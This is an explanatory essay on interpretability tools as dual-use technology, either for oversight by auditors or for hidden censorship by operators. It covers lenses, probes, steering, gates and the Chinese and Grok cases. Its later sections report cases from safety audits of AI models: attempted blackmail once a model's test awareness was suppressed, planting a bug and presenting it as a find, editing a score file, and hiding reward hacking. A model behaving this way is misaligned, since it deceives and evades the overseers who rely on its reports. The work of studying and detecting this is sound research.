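# Interpretability tools as dual-use technology: can transparency for oversight be separated from transparency for control?

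## Reading and changing a model's internal state

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Its tools turn a network's internal numbers into a form people can read, and some also let people change those numbers. The tools are dual-use because an outside inspector can use them to check a model, and the company or state that runs the model can use them to manage what the public receives from it.

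In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's language model, to think of a sport and then name it in one word. They took the numbers the model had computed at the colon just before its answer and ran them through the Jacobian lens, a tool they developed that returns a ranked list of words. "Soccer" stood out in the list, and the model then answered "Soccer". Across fourteen categories, including countries, languages and animals, the ranking in the list usually followed the ranking of the model's likely answers.

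A model's choice of sport matters little. Suppose instead that the reading is taken at the colon just before a bank's model gives its verdict on a loan, or before a state chatbot describes a corruption case. An auditor wants the reading because it may reveal a reason for the answer that the answer omits. The bank or the ministry may want it too, because it comes before the first word, in time to block or change the answer.

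### How text becomes activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it starts by swapping each token for a vector, a list of numbers that usually runs to several thousand. The vectors then go up through a stack of layers. In each layer two components read the vector and add something to it. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time, and researchers have traced much of a model's recall of facts to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

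$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the intermediate vector after attention's addition. The formula omits a rescaling step. Each layer adds to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus the contributions of all layers so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

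Activations are the numbers that a model computes on its way from input to output, including those in the residual stream. They change with every input, whereas the weights are set during training and stay the same until somebody trains the model again.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed unembedding matrix, $W_U$. This gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token.

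The model therefore outputs a word only after all its layers have run. At the colon in the soccer test, it had processed the entire request but had not begun its answer, and the activations in its upper layers already favoured one sport. "Decision" here is shorthand for a state of the activations that makes one answer much more likely than the rest. The software that picks tokens usually does so partly at random, so the model does not always give the most likely answer.

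The interval can be longer than a single token. *J-Space* (2026), a beginner's introduction to the Jacobian lens, recounts a test in which the model had to continue a verse whose first line ends in "night". The lens showed the planned rhyme, "fight", before the model had written the words leading up to it, so anyone reading the activations at that point could know the rhyme several words in advance.

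### Directions, probes, steering and gates

A single neuron often responds to several concepts with no evident connection, and most concepts have no neuron of their own, so researchers look for patterns across the whole vector.

A direction is a vector in a model's activation space that corresponds to a concept. The best-known example is the refusal direction. To find it, researchers average the model's activations over prompts it refuses and subtract the average over matched prompts it answers. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may be only one of several ways a model represents a concept, so finding the refusal direction does not guarantee that researchers have found every way the model represents refusal.

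A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and scores whether a concept is present. The simplest kind measures how far an activation extends along a direction $v$, which is the inner product $\langle h, v\rangle$. In one case from the survey, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) took a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in the prompt, such as the year 2024, sets off a harmful policy. They built a detector from the difference between two sorts of text, one in which an assistant says that it is doing something dangerous and one in which it denies this. The texts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The detector's score still separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.)

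A good probe shows that information can be extracted from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information. Activations can carry information from earlier steps that no later layer uses. This hardly matters when the probe serves as an alarm, but it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to change the model's behaviour through the direction the probe found.

Steering means changing activations while the model runs, so that its output changes although its weights do not. The usual recipe adds a multiple of a direction:

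$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

Adding the refusal direction makes the model more likely to decline a request, and subtracting it makes the model more likely to comply. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The method needs no retraining, so it takes little compute, but a direction that works on one model or one kind of prompt may fail on another. The change may also affect concepts other than the intended one.

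A gate is a rule that blocks, replaces or resamples an output when a reading passes a threshold. For example, a gate might send the user a refusal in place of the answer if a probe for weapon recipes scores above 0.9. A gate doesn't change the model's internals. It needs a reading and the ability to intercept outputs before they reach the user. An operator already has that ability, but an auditor who reads the same score usually doesn't and can only report it.

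### The Jacobian lens

A probe tests for a concept chosen in advance, but an auditor often does not know what to look for. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) helps in such cases because it draws its candidate words from the model's entire vocabulary. It shows what an activation does by identifying which words become more likely when the activation changes slightly.

A small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through the remaining layers and changes the final vector at that position and, because attention carries information forward, at later positions too. When the change to the activation is small enough, the resulting change in the final vector is very nearly proportional to it. Each entry of the Jacobian matrix gives how much one number in the final vector changes per unit of change in one number in the activation.

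On a single prompt this table mixes two things. One is the general tendency of the activation to make the model output certain words, and the other is whatever use this particular text happens to make of it. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the general tendency, so they averaged over positions and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, which they drew from text resembling ordinary training data:

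$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average, and $t'$ runs over the present position and all later ones in the prompt. Including later positions lets the lens pick up words that the model may output further on, or would output if asked. The result is one square matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer.

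Reading an activation then takes a single line:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ stands in for all the layers after $\ell$. The result is then rescaled (the "norm" in the formula), multiplied by $W_U$ and passed through softmax, just as the model itself does after its final layer. The highest-scoring entries are the reading.

A toy model with only two numbers in its residual stream illustrates the role of $J_\ell$. At the top of the stack, the first number counts towards the word "spider" and the second towards "and". The later layers, on average, swap the two numbers, and $J_\ell$ represents that swap. An activation of (0, 3) in a middle layer therefore favours "spider", because it will arrive at the top as (3, 0). Reading the activation without accounting for the swap would give "and" instead.

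An older tool, the logit lens, makes that mistake. Introduced in 2020 by a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist, it applies $W_U$ directly to the activations of a middle layer. This is equivalent to setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, which assumes that the later layers don't change the coordinates. That assumption is nearly true close to the final layer but fails in earlier ones. *J-Space* compares the two tools on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows fillers such as "been" and "not" in the earlier layers displayed, "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21, ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24, and then shows "legs" and "claws".

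That example covers only one prompt on one small model. Gurnee and colleagues made a broader comparison using six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. The J-lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets, though the margin was modest on two of them. It did so even when averaged over as few as ten prompts, and increasing that number to 1,000 brought only small gains. Gurnee and colleagues invented the J-lens and tested it on their own company's models, which is a reason for some caution, but they have published the code so others can repeat the work on open models.

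The third tool in the comparison, the tuned lens, uses a matrix for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. It predicts the next token better than the other two tools at every depth, while the J-lens predicts it worst through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage of the J-lens, since a tool that jumps straight to the answer hides the steps that led there. In one of their tests, Sonnet 4.5 was told to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying out a sentence about a painting. The J-lens gave "nine" and then, in higher layers, "seven", though neither number appears in the copied sentence. The soccer test therefore understates the method's value, because anyone who only wants to know the next word can simply run the model. The J-lens is most useful when the words it lists never appear in the output.

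### What the lens costs and what it misses

Once the matrices exist, a reading takes only one matrix multiplication per layer, so it can be run over transcripts in bulk. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models that reuses the construction, describes making the matrices by running unlabelled text through the frozen model and computing derivatives backwards from the final layers to the earlier ones. Someone who can only send questions and read answers therefore cannot build a lens. The matrices also fit only one checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), so a lens built for last month's version may not work on this month's.

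The same construction also gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Each row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$ is a vector for one token and can be used as a ready-made probe, and Gurnee and colleagues use the same vectors for steering. A reader can also combine the lens's results for several words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines a model built to study whether a model can register a test without mentioning it. The paper sums the probabilities that the lens gives to a set of words about evaluation and measures how well the total predicts the model's behaviour. With a threshold on that total, the lens could serve as the detector for a gate.

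Gurnee and colleagues list most of the lens's considerable limits. It has one entry per token, and many concepts need more than one token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a human has to connect the two. "Photosynthesis" shows up as "phot". The researchers built an extension for about 12,700 common words that handles long words roughly as well as short ones, but somebody has to choose the vocabulary in advance. Like the tuned lens, it also sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

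The lens is also useful only at certain depths. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. On Sonnet 4.5, they are meaningful from about 38% to about 92% of the way up, after which they only predict the next token. Nobody yet knows whether the early layers lack meaningful content of this kind or the lens fails to detect it there. Even within the useful range, the people who built the tool can't make sense of some readings.

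A list of words also has no grammar, so it can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without indicating how they relate. The reader can guess the relation in that example, but often cannot when the list contains "fraud". That word fits equally well whether the model is about to commit fraud or has just spotted it in the document it is reading.

Finally, the lens captures only a small part of a model's internal activity. At any point, about 25 of its directions are active above chance, and together they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Much routine processing, such as keeping a text fluent, largely bypasses these directions, and a harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough might bypass them too. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that monitoring these readings is enough to catch a misaligned model, although audits with the lens have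 revealed motives that the models' outputs did not show.

These gaps are probably a bigger problem for the auditor than for the company. An auditor wants to certify that a bad motive is absent, and a tool with blind spots cannot support that. A company that wants to catch most answers on an awkward topic can tolerate a few misses, and it can also check the finished text.

### Who reads and who runs

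Arguments about these tools often involve four roles. The developer trains the model and normally holds the weights. The operator runs the model and decides what its users receive. The user sends an input and gets an output. The overseer checks the model on behalf of others, and may be an outside auditor, a public institute, a regulator or the developer's own safety team.

The developer and operator of a model are often the same company, as when Anthropic serves Claude to the public, but they can be different. A firm that builds a product on another company's model over the internet can write hidden instructions and filter the answers, but it cannot steer the model's activations because it has no access to them or to the weights. If the model is open-weight, like Gemma, anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights, fit a lens, steer the model and serve the result to others.

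What a party can do with interpretability tools depends on its access to the model. Internal access, or white-box access, is permission to read a model's weights and activations and sometimes to change them. Output-only access, or black-box access, is permission only to send inputs and see outputs. An operator that holds the weights has internal access without asking anyone. Users have output-only access, and outside overseers normally do too, unless the developer grants them internal access.

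A developer's own safety team is both overseer and operator. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes how the company used the J-lens in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Anthropic was checking the model on the public's behalf, but it would also decide what the public got from the model. The staff who search for hidden motives work for the same management as the staff who set the filters. Any policy that gives interpretability tools to overseers but withholds them from operators has to specify how it treats such teams. It cannot simply exclude them, because they currently do a good deal of the oversight.

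Undisclosed control, in which an operator alters a model's outputs without telling the people who receive them, is more worrying than open control. If an operator blocks weapon recipes and tells its users, they can judge that decision and complain about it. An operator can exert undisclosed control by steering the model or by using a gate that resamples its answers.

There are three possible ways to allow oversight while preventing undisclosed control. A tool might let people read a model's internal state without helping them change it. An access arrangement might give readings to one party and withhold the means of intervention from another. Or a rule might let the operator keep the power to intervene but forbid its secret use, with some way to detect violations.

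## The view that the tools serve whoever holds them

The refusal direction is the difference between two averages of activations, and the same recipe gives a direction for any two sets of prompts, A and B:

$$v = \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B$$

If set A holds requests for weapon recipes and set B holds harmless requests of similar form, a probe along $v$ detects requests for weapon recipes. If set A instead holds questions about a corruption case, the same subtraction produces a probe that detects those questions, whatever the reason for choosing them. An operator who wants the model to decline such questions can then add the refusal direction whenever the new probe fires.

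On this view, interpretability tools don't inherently favour oversight, and their effect depends on who holds them. The fullest statement of the view is Ball and Hackemann's *Position* (2026), which covers not just interpretability but alignment more broadly, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Its full title says that the alignment community is unintentionally building a censor's toolkit. Sarah Ball is a doctoral researcher in AI at LMU Munich, and Phil Hackemann is a political scientist. Their paper won an award at ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, according to LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026).

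### From neutral methods to censorship

Ball and Hackemann start from a common definition of alignment as the aim of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. The definition doesn't specify which humans. Methods that meet it will push a model towards whatever values somebody supplies, so they call the methods "purpose-agnostic". Whoever defines the values decides whether the system protects people or oppresses them. Researchers seem to spend little time on that choice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes work on value alignment for rarely trying to define values at all.

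The next step in the argument is that harmful uses need no special techniques. Ball and Hackemann discuss two such uses: censorship, which puts information out of users' reach, and manipulation, which distorts what users believe, often without their knowing. A developer can teach a model to refuse bomb-making questions by collecting examples and training the model to decline them. The same procedure will teach it to decline questions about a massacre. For manipulation, an operator can use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the language model to score well. An operator who chooses raters for their politics and briefs them carefully will get a model that shares their slant.

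Control rests with states and the companies that train large models. Governments mostly do not build the models, but they can compel those who do, for instance by broadening a legal category such as "harmful content" to cover dissent. The companies choose the data, the training targets and the filters. Ball and Hackemann largely set aside third parties who adapt existing models, because they have less money and reach fewer people.

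Ball and Hackemann stress on the paper's project page that the threat is a person misusing a method that works, not a model pursuing its own goals. A better classifier design that catches weapon recipes with fewer false alarms will also, if trained on other examples, catch criticism of a government with fewer false alarms. Blocking jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, stops would-be criminals but also people trying to get around a censor. Some critics therefore want to keep jailbreaks possible as a safeguard for free speech, and to stop alignment research altogether. Ball and Hackemann report that position but reject a halt, citing suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots, the help that unrestricted models would give criminals and terrorists, and the higher stakes once AI systems act with little supervision.

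### What each kind of control costs

Developers can shape a model before, during or after its main training, and the cost varies considerably. Ball and Hackemann compare the options.

| | Filtering the pre-training data | Post-training | Control at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pre-training pipeline | Model weights | The running system |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
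| Skill | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

These ratings are the two researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but the pattern is plausible. During pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of text. A list of forbidden words can remove a named event from that text, but removing a viewpoint takes a classifier that recognises it in many wordings. The model cannot repeat what was removed unless someone supplies it later, through further training or in the prompt. However, changing the policy means retraining the model from scratch.

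Post-training includes both the human ratings described above and methods that use written guidelines, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Written guidelines are easier to misuse in one respect, because rewriting a page of principles takes less work than gathering new ratings. The changes that post-training makes to a model last unless further training removes them, though a clever prompt can get around them.

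Run-time control consists of system prompts, which are hidden instructions that an operator places before the user's message, and classifiers that check the input or the finished text. An operator can change a system prompt in minutes and reverse the change when somebody notices. But this control is shallow, because the model still has the forbidden information and can output it. A censor has to choose between this cheap method and a thorough one that is slow and expensive, or pay for both.

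### China's rules and Grok's instructions

Most of the evidence that states already use these methods for political ends comes from China. The Cyberspace Administration of China and several ministries issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which came into force on August 15, 2023. As Ball and Hackemann report, the measures require generated content to follow "socialist core values" and forbid output that incites subversion of state power or harms the nation's image. The measures' general provisions also tell providers to make their services more transparent and their output more accurate and reliable, much of which a European consumer agency could also require.

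The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024), reported that the regulator requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model gives safe answers, and to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will decline. A longer extract in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) adds that roughly half of the questions to be declined concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, and that operators must cut off a user who asks improper questions three times in a row or five times in a day. The Journal attributes the size of the test sets to people familiar with the matter, so the numbers come from good reporting rather than the text of a law.

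The regulator apparently wants more than refusals. According to Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*, a secondhand news item, standards published in February 2024 bar models from declining more than 5% of the questions in a safety test. This limit presumably doesn't cover questions that a model has to decline. If the item is right, a company cannot pass by having its model avoid politics. The model has to give acceptable answers, which brings the rules closer to manipulation in Ball and Hackemann's sense.

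Ball and Hackemann also describe an episode in which Financial Times journalists watched Yi-large, a Chinese model, produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Ball and Hackemann presume that this was done by an output filter, which would have checked the text after the model wrote it.

Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that the authorities took down nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months, but that some officials hesitated to regulate more for fear of holding back the country's AI.

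Another piece of Ball and Hackemann's evidence fits their thesis less well. Western models also give censored answers when people prompt them in Simplified Chinese, because the state has already censored the Chinese text available for training. This is a serious finding about censorship, but the models' developers did not intend this result, and alignment research played no part in it.

The main case involving a private company is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects including left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and the chatbot's tone soon shifted, apparently because of edits to its system prompt. One edit added an instruction to be more "politically incorrect". After some of the updates, Grok produced antisemitic answers, praise of Hitler and denial of the Holocaust's death toll. Probably nobody at the company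 wanted all of that, so the episode shows that this kind of control is easy to exert but crude.

Ball and Hackemann add that somebody purposely realigned Grok to promote Musk's agenda, citing its claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa as an example. This is less certain than they suggest, because one New York Times article they cite is headlined "Employee's change caused xAI's chatbot to veer into South African politics", which leaves open whether Musk wanted the change. The headline suggests that one employee with the right access could alter what a chatbot told the public.

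### Whether all editing is censorship

If safety and censorship use the same methods, the word "censorship" may end up covering everything a developer does to a model after collecting its data. In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, Mona Wang, who studies online censorship, and Kerem Göksel, a language-model engineer, accept that result. They define censorship as any intentional suppression of content from an information system by states and corporations, and conclude that all alignment qualifies, though they don't think censorship is always objectionable. By replacing the flattering name "alignment", they aim to get people to ask the same questions about a chatbot's restrictions that they already ask about a social network's.

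The price of that move is that the word no longer separates a refused bomb recipe from a refused history question. Ball and Hackemann want to keep the difference. They grant that every form of alignment suppresses or alters output in some way, and that societies disagree about where free speech ends. They then offer two tests, and a use that meets either one counts as misuse even on the strictest definition:

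- it violates internationally recognised human rights, including the freedoms of expression and thought and access to information in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights; or
- it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it.

The tests handle clear cases well. Blocking questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre fails the human rights test, while refusing to explain how to build a bomb passes both. Less clear cases are harder because Article 29 of the Declaration allows legal limits that serve morality, public order and the general welfare in a democratic society. Governments that censor usually claim to be protecting public order, and somebody has to judge whether the claim is honest and whether the society is democratic. The Declaration also addresses companies less directly than states.

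The private-interest test may have the opposite problem and count too much as misuse. Wang and Göksel describe an instruction that OpenAI added to ChatGPT's system prompt in the months before the 2024 American presidential election, which had the model refuse general requests about voting procedures, such as how to vote by mail. Most users could not see the instruction or appeal against it, and it kept useful civic information from them. It also probably spared the company some embarrassment over wrong answers. Without knowing the company's motive, one cannot use the test to decide whether this was misuse or ordinary caution about a model that makes mistakes.

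Outsiders tend not to know the motive. The verdict on Grok and South Africa depends on whether the change served the owner or came from an employee acting alone. Hackemann told LMU that a model may decline a question because it lacks the knowledge or because somebody made it withhold the answer, so a refusal by itself doesn't settle much either. The tests therefore define what would make an act wrong, but outsiders often can't apply them. The tests also depend only on whose interests an act serves and what it does to users, not on the technique, as one would expect if the techniques are neutral.

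### Changing who holds the tools

Ball and Hackemann's remedies follow from their diagnosis. If no redesign of the methods can prevent their misuse, the remedies are to monitor whoever uses them and to make sure that several parties have them.

Ball and Hackemann want developers to release their alignment policies, methods, datasets and model internals, at least to independent auditors. The EU's AI Act already requires providers to disclose some information about training to the authorities, a requirement Ball and Hackemann would extend. They concede that disclosure rules fail when the provider is beyond the law's reach or the state itself is abusing the tools. For these cases they propose standard benchmarks for suppressed information and political bias, which anyone could run on a model without its provider's help. Existing benchmarks cover only narrow topics, such as Chinese censorship,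 or use a left–right scale built for one country.

A benchmark can show that a model refuses certain questions, but the operator can change the served system the day after the test. Ball and Hackemann rate run-time control as easy to alter in their own table. Eulerpool quotes a developer at a Shanghai company who said that models have to respond during the regulator's tests, but that nobody pays attention once they go live. This is one anonymous remark about one regulator, but anyone running a public benchmark once a year would face the same difficulty and have less power to punish.

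They also call for competition between models, similar to a varied press, because knowing that a model is slanted helps little without an alternative. And they want users and researchers to take the risk more seriously. They are scathing about the impact statements that conferences ask for, and note that ICML's guidelines allow a stock sentence in many cases. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), which presents a new steering method, shows how routine acknowledging dual use has become. It calls activation steering inherently dual-use, lists manipulation as a danger, and recommends safeguards, documentation and accountability in general terms.

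### Extending the argument to interpretability

Ball and Hackemann write about alignment methods in general. The run-time layer they describe consists of system prompts and text classifiers, and none of their documented cases involves anyone reading or changing activations. They mention model internals as something that developers withhold and auditors ought to see. Their argument therefore needs further support before it can be applied to lenses, probes and steering, and the neutral arithmetic of $v$ is not enough.

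The tools have to work inside a service with many users, and *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this look feasible. Earlier tools were built for a single device or an offline experiment, while companies split large models across many chips. The paper describes a system that reads every layer and steers the model during ordinary operation, for models of up to 70 billion parameters. An auditor could use it too, but only the operator runs the service.

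A censor also needs the two contrasting sets of prompts from which researchers compute a direction. The Chinese rules happen to produce both, with several thousand questions that a model must decline and others that it must answer. Neither the Journal's reporting nor Ball and Hackemann's paper describes a company using the lists this way.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds that steering is powerful for regulating a model's mood but unreliable for constraints on facts or identity. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi, Sukidi et al., 2025), a survey of methods that read and edit activations, reports that on some datasets steering pushed nearly half of the examples the wrong way. A ministry that wants one fixed account of an event would find this unreliability unattractive. A probe attached to a gate would probably suit it better, since the probe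 only has to recognise the topic for the gate to return a prepared text.

An operator may also have little reason to use interpretability tools. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2025) conceded that methods based on interpretability did not yet outperform baselines that ignore a model's internals. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) claims that someone with internal access could shift a model towards biased or deceptive content while keeping it fluent, in ways that simple prompting cannot. But this is a warning in an impact statement, and it concerns diffusion language models, a less common type that refines a whole text over several passes. Ball and Hackemann list a similar but more general objection, that governments have other means of censorship and can simply ban a model, but they do not reply to it directly. One possible reply is that a ban is visible, while an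 altered answer may not be. That reply works less well for steering, because a hidden system prompt can be just as hard to see and needs almost no resources.

Finally, the operator has to be the one who misuses the tools, but most interpretability researchers who write "dual-use" mean misuse by someone else. *Kernelized Activation Steering* is particularly concerned with jailbreaks. Barez and colleagues treat malicious use as an adversarial risk from attackers who evade safeguards. A smaller group extends the concern to control over what users may read. Bartoszcze and colleagues warn that these methods could suppress viewpoints or censor content, and *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) notes that its own method can strengthen a model's censorship as well as weaken it.

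The remedy depends on who is expected to misuse the tools. *What Can We Actually Steer?* considers an adversary who gains access to a model's activations, and it concludes that developers must secure the weights and the interfaces to the activations. That would keep out attackers, but it would also keep out outside auditors unless someone made an exception for them, and it would leave the operator in sole possession of the tools.

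## The view that the tools favour oversight

Even if interpretability techniques are neutral in themselves, they may be more useful to an auditor than to an operator. An operator who wants a model to avoid a topic can write one line in a system prompt, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model has a motive it never mentions has no method that simple.

The argument needs three premises. First, a model's activations can show things that its outputs hide. Second, operators can already shape what users receive by cheaper means, so interpretability tools add little to their power. Third, published methods let outsiders check companies and states that would otherwise check themselves. Ball and Hackemann's own cost comparison supports the claim that other means are cheaper. Most of the experimental evidence concerns the first premise.

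### Signs of test awareness and deceit

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to the model as it read the emails, before it had written anything. The lens listed "leverage" and "blackmail" where the emails mention the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice. Early in the prompt it also listed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the scenario as staged.

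To find out whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the lens directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake" and "simulation", from the activations. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The unaltered model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of runs it stated in its reasoning that it was being tested. With the directions removed, it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

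Someone who read only the ordinary transcripts would have found no attempts. But the model usually wrote down its recognition, and in most of the altered runs it still declined on ethical grounds. The researchers also had to edit the activations to get this result, so an auditor allowed only to read them could not have obtained it.

In other cases, the model's text revealed less about its intent. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the verb "add", before the text contained any word to do with deception. In another test, the model had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. As it typed the false numbers, the lens listed "manipulation". An attentive reader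 could have spotted the edited file in the transcript, but only the lens gave a sign of intent. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often the same words would appear during innocent work.

Two models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave allow a better comparison, because each has a clean counterpart. One was trained on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, forced each answer to begin with "I", and counted words such as "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" among the lens's top ten. The readings contained many such words for the cheating model and almost none for the clean one.

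The words were already common after the model was trained on the documents, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. The lens may therefore have detected what the model had learned about cheating rather than an intention to cheat. It found no signal on requests unrelated to code, so an auditor who tested only general conversation would have missed the problem.

The other model believed that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, had certain biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. It exploited these biases and hid that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words for all three types of prompt, including one unrelated to the biases, but never for the clean model. Neither word appeared with the logit lens. However, the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have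 seen them listed alongside "assistant" and "chat".

### Activations described in sentences

A tool that produces sentences relies less on the auditor's guesses. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe such a tool, which Anthropic published in May 2026. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, takes one activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average error:

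$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. A description that lets the reconstructor recover the activations must carry much of the information in them. The formula doesn't require the description to be readable, so the researchers first train the verbalizer on summaries written by another Claude model. The reconstructions capture 30–40% of the variation in the activations after this first stage and 60–80% by the end of training.

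The main use so far has been to look for test awareness that a model doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, picked 50 random tokens from each response, and flagged a response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. As a control, they ran the same procedure on 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding assistant and flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

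Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the descriptions showed signs of awareness in 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions while coding, and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. They showed such signs in under 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model takes a situation for a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure of test awareness changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered the model away from it. When they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed level, though several differences were within the noise. The percentages mean little, because sampling more tokens would produce more flags. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness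 than the model openly stated.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also concede that an auditor might learn something similar by asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. This would need no internal access, but it relies on the model answering honestly, and the auditor may be trying to find out whether the model is honest.

This is probably the best evidence that overseers need to see more than a model's outputs. A good result on a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves well because it recognises the test, and an overseer who sees only outputs may be unable to tell.

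But the descriptions can be false. One description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Auditors can check a claim like that against the text, but they cannot check a claim about the model's reasoning in this way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and try to confirm them by other methods.

The tool also needs a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. This limits an operator who wants to screen all its traffic more than an auditor who can choose a few suspicious passages, which fits the view that the tools favour oversight. Probes and the Jacobian lens need much less compute, so they don't give auditors this advantage.

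### Searching for a planted motive

Case studies don't show whether an auditor could find a problem without knowing what to look for. To test that, researchers plant a motive in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that in 2025 three of four teams found the motive planted in a model that exploited the biases of reward models. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes what appears to be the same exercise and says that some teams made productive use of interpretability tools.

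Anthropic explains, however, that in its earlier experiments the tools worked by helping the auditor find the training data that had caused the behaviour. An outside auditor may not have access to that data, and some bad behaviour may not come from any particular documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an AI agent as the auditor. The agent audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on text about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, and had learned to act on 47 of them and conceal it. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Without access to the training data, agents won between 12% and 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

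That is at least a fourfold improvement, but the better-equipped agents still failed about six times out of seven. Agents that could search the documents from the model's first stage of training found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoder was nearly a distraction for them. The tool partly made up for missing data, but using it still required the model's weights, because the researchers built the autoencoder from the misaligned model.

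### Audits in which internal tools added little

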